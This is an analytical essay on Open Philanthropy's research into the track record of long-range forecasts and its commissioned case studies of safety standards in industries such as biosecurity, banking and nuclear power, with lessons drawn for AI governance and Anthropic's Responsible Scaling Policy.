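Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did as well as forecasts for 10 years, with success rates of 37% and 34%. This is less encouraging for long-term planning than it sounds, because the scoring rule allowed an error of three years on a 10-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year forecast. Errors could therefore grow in proportion to the length of the forecast without lowering the success rate.

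Muehlhauser himself objected to how Mullins calculated the 21% for a random guess. Mullins assumed that predicted dates were spread evenly over 36 years and that events could fall anywhere within 59 years, then worked out how often the two would match. This method makes sense only if every forecast is about when something will first happen, and many were not. In the notes to the 2019 study as Open Philanthropy first published it, Muehlhauser cites a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. Another forecast, that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, could not be judged by when something first happened.

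Mullins wrote that Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the research, would use the results to identify long-term funding opportunities more reliably. Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser later judged that nobody should draw major conclusions from them, though others might rescore the forecasts by different methods.

### Expert forecasts after 25 years

Better evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' forecasts of world politics in the 1980s and 1990s and recorded probabilities from the start. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Experts had predicted roughly 16% of the variation in short-term outcomes and 13% in longer-term ones. He also noted that most of the 25-year forecasts would come due by 2022.

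Open Philanthropy then helped to pay for the analysis. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, which appeared online in 2023. In the acknowledgements, they thank Muehlhauser for his "prodding and support" and say that the article might never have existed without him. Open Philanthropy's historical research therefore had a documented result, although that result was more research rather than a grant to reduce a risk.

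Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

(f − x)²,

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

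On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. For the 10-year and 25-year forecasts, the specialists also clearly beat two simple rules, predicting no change anywhere and predicting the true average rate of change everywhere. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as forecasts looked further ahead. This difference between the two subjects counts against any general claim that long-range forecasting is possible or impossible.

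In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and his co-authors scored forecasters on how well they separated events that happened from events that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In forecasts about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Tetlock and his co-authors attribute such high scores to fairly easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

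The evidence base is very small. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 took part in 1997. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries on the list that openly became nuclear powers over the whole period. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that the forecasters had worked in a hurry and that the long-range questions had never been a priority. An outside commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, still credited Tetlock's team with assessing predictions systematically instead of hand-picking a good or bad one.

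The questions are also a poor match for AI. The researchers chose matters that change slowly and have known warning signs, so that a forecaster could start from how often such changes had happened before. Expecting little change worked well for most borders, but it could be exactly wrong for transformative AI, which would have no precedent.

### The dispute over futurists

Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, took up the same problem in *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, published on June 30, 2022. He drew on work by the research firm Arb, which had scored old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He contrasted their predictions with the case for transformative AI, which rested on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours. The literature is thin, and EA Forum's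 short reference entry *Long-range forecasting* cites only Karnofsky's article and Muehlhauser's 2019 study.

The blogger Dan Luu reached a much less reassuring conclusion. He found that people who applied a few big ideas to every subject generally predicted poorly, whether or not the ideas were correct. Those who did relatively well knew their subject deeply and had a record of learning from their mistakes. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, calls Luu's review the more thorough one and quotes it at length.

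Karnofsky judged a group's overall record "fine", while Luu asked what separated good predictors from bad ones. Luu's question is more useful to a funder, which has to decide whose forecasts to trust. Thousands of hours of staff work may produce the deep knowledge Luu looked for, but not a record of corrected mistakes when the forecasts concern an event decades away.

### Forecasts in the funder's own decisions

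Because evidence was scarce, Open Philanthropy staff began producing their own by recording forecasts with probabilities in an internal template when they investigated a grant. Muehlhauser said in 2019 that they would continue doing this so that the funder might eventually learn how well it predicts. Many staff had spent hours training to match their confidence to their accuracy. He acknowledged that staff wrote the forecasts very quickly and that many were too imprecise to score, because the things that mattered most to a grant were the hardest to define.

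Sempere describes nearly the reverse problem in public AI forecasting, where platforms ask precise questions that few decisions depend on, such as how many papers on language processing will appear by 2030. He suggests asking instead whether particular safety research agendas will succeed, or how Open Philanthropy will later judge its own AI safety grants. He concedes that these might make worse forecasting questions. Open Philanthropy's internal forecasts support his concern, since their closeness to real decisions made them hard to score.

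In its best-known forecast, made in 2016, the funder gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Berger and Oehlsen recall that this felt very bold at the time, but say such views now seem "accurate or even conservative". They say the estimate rested partly on the rate of progress at the time, and do not mention the study of past hype. Events since have favoured the funder's reading. Berger and Oehlsen point out that AI progress regularly makes its benchmarks obsolete, and that when they wrote, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus was June 2033.

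Nobody can score Open Philanthropy's 10% forecast yet, and one outcome will never be strong evidence of whether it was sound. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, the forecast will get a Brier score of 0.81, while a 40% forecast would get 0.36 (lower is better). If it doesn't arrive, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.16. Calling the estimate conservative implies that the right probability was higher, and that judgment depends on the evidence available in 2016 as well as on what happened next.

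Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks Open Philanthropy made a bad mistake, opposite to the one its critics used to fear. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on December 20, 2025, he accused the funder of expecting advanced AI too late, underrating the chance that it would be ruinous, and letting these beliefs control its funding. His main example on timing was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, whose median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI was about 30 years away. He did not accept the 10% estimate as a defence. He also acknowledged that he was an outsider and asked people with better information to correct him.

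A participant in the same discussion who had some inside knowledge agreed with part of the criticism, saying that in about 2020 the organisation's view amounted to a median of roughly 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. Others disputed the conclusions drawn from this. One had the sense that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk, because many staff thought grants could achieve more in those scenarios. Another pointed out that the funder had been much less wrong than professional forecasters about the cost of training runs. Cotra's report had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while a group of top-rated forecasters said in 2022 that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million.

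The second of these points is a fair defence of the forecast, but it does not address the complaint about money. A forecast with a median of 30 years can also give a 10% chance within 16 years, and a funder can reasonably spend most of its budget preparing for that 10%. Whether Open Philanthropy did so depends on what staff assumed when they approved or rejected particular grants, and it has published little about that. The historical studies probably did not cause any delay, because Muehlhauser's 2016 study weakened a common reason for expecting AI to take a long time.

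## Safety standards in other industries and the limits of analogy

In May 2023, Holden Karnofsky invited researchers to write paid case studies of standards in other industries, with funding from Open Philanthropy. He wanted the studies to help people drafting AI safety standards, meaning published guidelines that AI companies can follow voluntarily or be legally required to follow, to reduce the risk of harm.

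### The theory behind the call

Karnofsky expected a standard to gain force in stages. First, a government agency, nonprofit or industry association publishes guidelines that reduce the risk without burdening companies more than necessary. Under these guidelines, a company might test its system for a certain dangerous capability and, if the system has it, hold the system back until certain safeguards are in place. Companies then announce that they will comply, perhaps because they agree with the guidelines, want good publicity or expect regulation anyway, and backing out after that damages their reputation. The standard gradually becomes stricter and better enforced, until governments can base national or even international regulation on it.

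Companies in other industries often follow standards written by outsiders, and some of those standards have later become law. But Karnofsky found that people working on AI disagreed about basic matters, such as who should write the standards and whether outside evaluators could be both independent and well informed. Standards also tend to develop slowly, and he hoped that learning from other industries would let people "speedrun" the process in case transformative AI came soon.

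The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone maintains almost 25,000 standards, so he had to be selective. He preferred standards for high-stakes activities such as nuclear power and drug development, especially those with difficult risk assessments or adversarial audits. He also wanted standards that had failed, such as bond credit ratings, which misstated risk and led supposedly conservative institutions to take on too much of it. Asking for failures partly addressed the selection problem in the funder's earlier histories of successful fields.

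Each study was to explain exactly how a standard worked and answer questions such as these:

- How did it begin, and did it come before or after the harm it addresses?
- Who writes and revises it, and how much say do companies and advocates have?
- Who audits the companies, how much can the auditors see, and what stops companies from gaming the audits?
- Which companies comply, why, and at what cost?
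- Does it achieve its purpose, and did it influence later regulation?

The project funded many quick studies instead of a few thorough ones. Karnofsky offered to pay $75 an hour or more for up to 50 hours of work per study, or at least $3,750 for the full 50 hours. Authors did not have to be experts. The Urban Institute's grant for the earlier history of philanthropy project worked out at roughly $33,000 to $44,000 per study.

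Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and she was among the people he thanked in the call for help or suggestions.

### The pilot on farm animals

Karnofsky had tried the method himself on farm animal welfare standards, a subject he knew very little about. He relied on a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on farm animals, and learned that several standards compete. Some largely codify common practice, and nearly all companies adopt them, while nonprofits maintain stricter ones that fewer companies join. People who revise a standard probably try to keep participation about the same, so the first draft may matter disproportionately.

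Bollard believed that activists, including protesters who took no part in writing standards, had done a lot to make companies accept higher standards. Once a company has signed up, it has reasons to comply even without audits, because a whistleblower or undercover investigation could expose it to accusations of fraud. Bollard also suggested listening to companies early in the drafting. Karnofsky passed this advice on to people working on AI standards, a small but documented use of the research. He did not say whether they followed it.

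The pilot relied on one person, whose job was to fund animal advocacy. Karnofsky also thought outsiders could check farm standards fairly easily but did not expect this to be true of AI, so the case was a poor match by his own criteria.

### The published studies

In June 2024, Karnofsky published a list of the studies whose authors had agreed to share them. It has 40 entries. The project had paid for most of them, but some authors worked without pay and others adapted work they had done for another purpose.

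| Area | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, biology and chemistry | 8 | Canadian biosecurity, drug development |
| Aviation | 4 | Airline safety audits |
| Nuclear | 6 | International safeguards, liability for accidents |
| Information security | 2 | ISO security standards |
| Finance | 5 | Bank stress tests, payment card security |
| Environment | 2 | Forest Stewardship Council |
| Miscellaneous | 13 | Car crash tests, fair trade, doping controls in boxing |

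A few entries depart from the original idea, including two about AI itself. One covers the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk, and the other covers how to withdraw AI models already in use.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied institutional review boards, the committees that oversee medical research on people. The boards arose after publicity about unethical experiments (AI Impacts, 2023). The American government requires institutions to regulate the research under federal rules instead of regulating it directly. Heninger's colleague Harlan Stewart studied the first two eco-labelling programmes in the United States. The programmes did not transform the consumer market as intended, but they may have influenced what institutions bought and helped to inspire other labels.

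### Canadian biosecurity

Rose Hadshar's *A case study of regulation done well* took about 16 hours. She relied mainly on Canadian government documents and a conversation with an employee of the regulator, the Centre for Biosecurity. For each finding, she estimated the probability that she would still believe it after another 40 hours of work.

Canada passed the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act in 2009 and brought it fully into effect in 2015. Laboratories need a licence to work with listed pathogens and toxins, and people who handle the most dangerous ones need a security clearance. Anyone who wants to study an agent missing from the official database must first assess its risk so the regulator can classify it. Laboratories must report accidental releases and infections. Researchers must notify their biological safety officer before doing work that makes an agent more virulent or transmissible.

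Hadshar was 75% confident that the system was quite effective compared with others, and 85% confident that compliance was very high. In 2021–22, laboratories dealt with 98% of compliance issues on time. The regulator had never revoked a licence, and there had been only one prosecution. She thought inspections and licence renewals made under-reporting by laboratories unlikely. But the 98% figure only measures how promptly laboratories fix known problems, so it doesn't show how many follow the rules in the first place.

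Hadshar was 60% confident of a related weakness, that the incentives favoured resolving problems over avoiding them. About 5% of the roughly 1,000 licence holders had an exposure incident each year, and the median report came six days after the incident. She was 70% confident that the system would handle very extreme events less effectively than ordinary ones. There are no data from before the act, so it is hard to tell how much the act reduced the risk.

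The regulator does not punish laboratories for reporting an incident, which probably leads to more reports. Reporting works well when small accidents give warning of larger ones, but it offers much less protection if the first serious accident is a catastrophe. Hadshar also saw important differences from AI, since scientists understand biological risks much better and governments have more influence over the riskiest biological work. Her contact at the regulator, who had worked in tobacco regulation, found that laboratories generally wanted to be safe, but expected commercial motives to matter more in AI.

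### The Basel Accords

The Canadian study concerned a binding law, so it could not show whether voluntary standards grow into regulation. Conrad Kunadu's *Scaling and sustaining standards*, which Open Philanthropy sponsored, came closer to showing this. Kunadu spent about six weeks studying the Basel Accords, international standards on matters such as how much capital banks must hold against their risks. Members of the Basel Committee agree on the standards and usually implement them through national law. Over 100 jurisdictions have adopted them to varying degrees, although the committee's members come from only 28.

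In 1974, the German bank Herstatt collapsed after bad bets on the dollar, and American banks that had sold it Deutschmarks never received their dollars. Central bankers then formed the Basel Committee, which at first produced only principles for supervision. The United States later pressed for a common capital standard, partly out of fear that Japanese banks were profiting from laxer rules. The first accord came in 1988 and was too simple to reduce financial risk effectively. The second followed in 2004 and the third in 2010, after the financial crisis.

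Kunadu concluded that consensus was essential, took many years to build and depended on earlier failures that had made the danger clear. Kunadu advised, with low confidence, against rushing into Basel-like international standards for AI without much more groundwork, and against relying on standards to slow AI down. Voluntary standards could still be very useful, mainly for putting in place the people, agenda and infrastructure that later standards would need.

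This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to speed up the process. People drafting AI standards can learn from the committee's mistakes in much less than 14 years, but they would still have to reach their own consensus, and the bankers reached theirs partly because they had lived through the failures.

### What became of the studies

Karnofsky wrote in June 2024 that he had found the studies informative and helpful. He had planned to publish his reflections on them, but writing these was taking so long that he released the list alone. He does not appear to have published the reflections since, so it is hard to know which studies changed his mind or what they changed it about.

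*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, September 2024) discusses promises by companies to adopt certain safeguards if their AI shows a certain dangerous capability. Karnofsky acknowledged that his main example, about expert-level advice on producing weapons, overlaps substantially with some companies' policies. The case studies can at most have refined the idea of if-then commitments, because his 2023 call had already described standards in which a test result triggers a safeguard.

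The link to Anthropic is more promising. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks from its models. He had by then read several dozen studies of standards, which probably had some influence on him, but this is an inference from his career.

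The new policy is also evidence about Karnofsky's original theory that a company would face consequences for abandoning a standard it had announced. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued, among its reasons for the change, that it would fall behind less responsible competitors if it slowed down alone. It also argued that the old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because this would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

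Evidently, the consequences of changing course were not serious enough to hold Anthropic to its earlier approach. It now has some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A similar problem arose with the Basel rules, which the United States wanted partly because it feared competitors with laxer capital requirements. In banking, however, governments could put the common rules into law.

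### Whether anyone knows how to verify safety

One early commenter on Karnofsky's call most wanted studies of fields where people had no clear idea how to verify safety. The commenter wrote that people more or less agree on what counts as safe in some areas, but nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe. They asked whether people had ever been confused about what safety required, or whether those setting the standard had ever given up on a simple checklist and asked companies for evidence.

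A member of the European committee that was writing standards for the EU's AI Act replied that expert disagreement was less of an obstacle than it seemed. If experts can't agree on how to verify that a system is safe enough, the standard gives that system no way to comply, and where the law requires compliance, the company may not sell it. The committee member added that the Act offers other legal routes to market, but that all of them involve some expert scrutiny.

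This reply works best when a standard has the force of law. A company that cannot meet a voluntary standard can decline to adopt it, and Karnofsky's theory starts with voluntary adoption. The committee's solution is therefore hardest to apply while AI companies are still deciding whether to take part.

Anthropic's experience supports the commenter. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of its new policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biological risk. The company's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing the tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

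In the policy, Anthropic therefore avoids specifying in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For the industry, it recommends that companies provide analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety, which resembles the kind of standard the commenter had asked about. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of research comparing AI with nuclear technology, describes a proposal to borrow the principle from nuclear regulation that developers must demonstrate that they keep certain risks below set thresholds. This principle places the burden of proof on developers but does not establish what would count as proof for an AI model.

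Comparison with other industries can also lead people to opposite conclusions about company policies. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, written after four to six months of research into safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, argues that the policies' core principles are wrong and that companies should abandon them. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) accepts that releasing a policy early and improving it later differs from risk management in more mature industries, but defends this approach as perhaps the best hope of developing workable practices fast enough. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI companies can safely learn by trial and error. Other industries' standards can't settle that, because it depends on how bad the first errors would be.

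### What a comparison can establish

A separate study, *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke 2021), found six cases of self-governance by scientists or companies that somewhat resembled AI development. Jia Yuan Loke did the research at the Center on Long-Term Risk and published it as an unpolished draft. The most successful cases were the physicists' efforts to keep nuclear research from Germany in 1939–40 and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Self-governance seemed more likely when the risk was salient, the government might otherwise step in, the field was small, and gatekeepers and respected scientists gave their support.

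Loke's cases partly support the last stage of Karnofsky's theory, because governments usually codified the rules afterwards. After Asilomar, for example, the National Institutes of Health made the conference's recommendations a condition of funding. But a voluntary standard can lead to official rules that demand less. The American government's document on screening orders for synthetic DNA was weaker than either of the industry's standards.

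Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. One commenter on Loke's study expected historical cases to be useful mostly for highlighting hypotheses, and less for showing which one is right.

In the standards project, the review boards and the Basel Accords both followed widely known failures, and Loke also found that visible risks encouraged action. These findings suggest that industries usually adopt strong standards only after an alarming event. To test this, researchers would need to look for industries that had an alarming event but produced no standard, and for industries that adopted standards without such an event.

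Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, defends a broader role for analogy. Her review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear technology. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, and that software is much harder to detect than nuclear material. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify approaches that would fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

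Many of the works she reviews warn that copying the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for AI, partly because inspectors can't track software as they track uranium. That may well be right, but the conclusion comes from knowing how AI works. The agency's history provides a model to examine and a record of its problems, including difficulties with enforcement.

One of the 43 works is a study by Zaidi and Dafoe of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. A grantee produced the study, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy commissioned it. Zaidi and Dafoe found that the shock of the atomic bomb briefly led powerful people to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics then eroded support. They also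 acknowledged the limits of learning from a single case with a possibly biased record.

The plan's failure shows that such an opportunity can pass quickly, but one case can't show how often this happens or which of the four causes mattered most. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, emphasise another explanation, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They infer that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

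Vermeer matches different kinds of AI to different models of governance. An international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that is expensive to acquire, could cause broad harm and depends on physical assets governments can monitor. The looser model of the internet may suit AI with minimal risks. For AI that is both accessible and dangerous, Vermeer suggests looking to the governance of genetic engineering and is wary of the approach governments took to encryption.

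This makes the choice of precedent less arbitrary, but it requires first judging how dangerous a given system is and how many people can obtain it. Both can also change during a system's life. A model that only a few companies can afford to train may initially suit nuclear-style controls, but once its weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.
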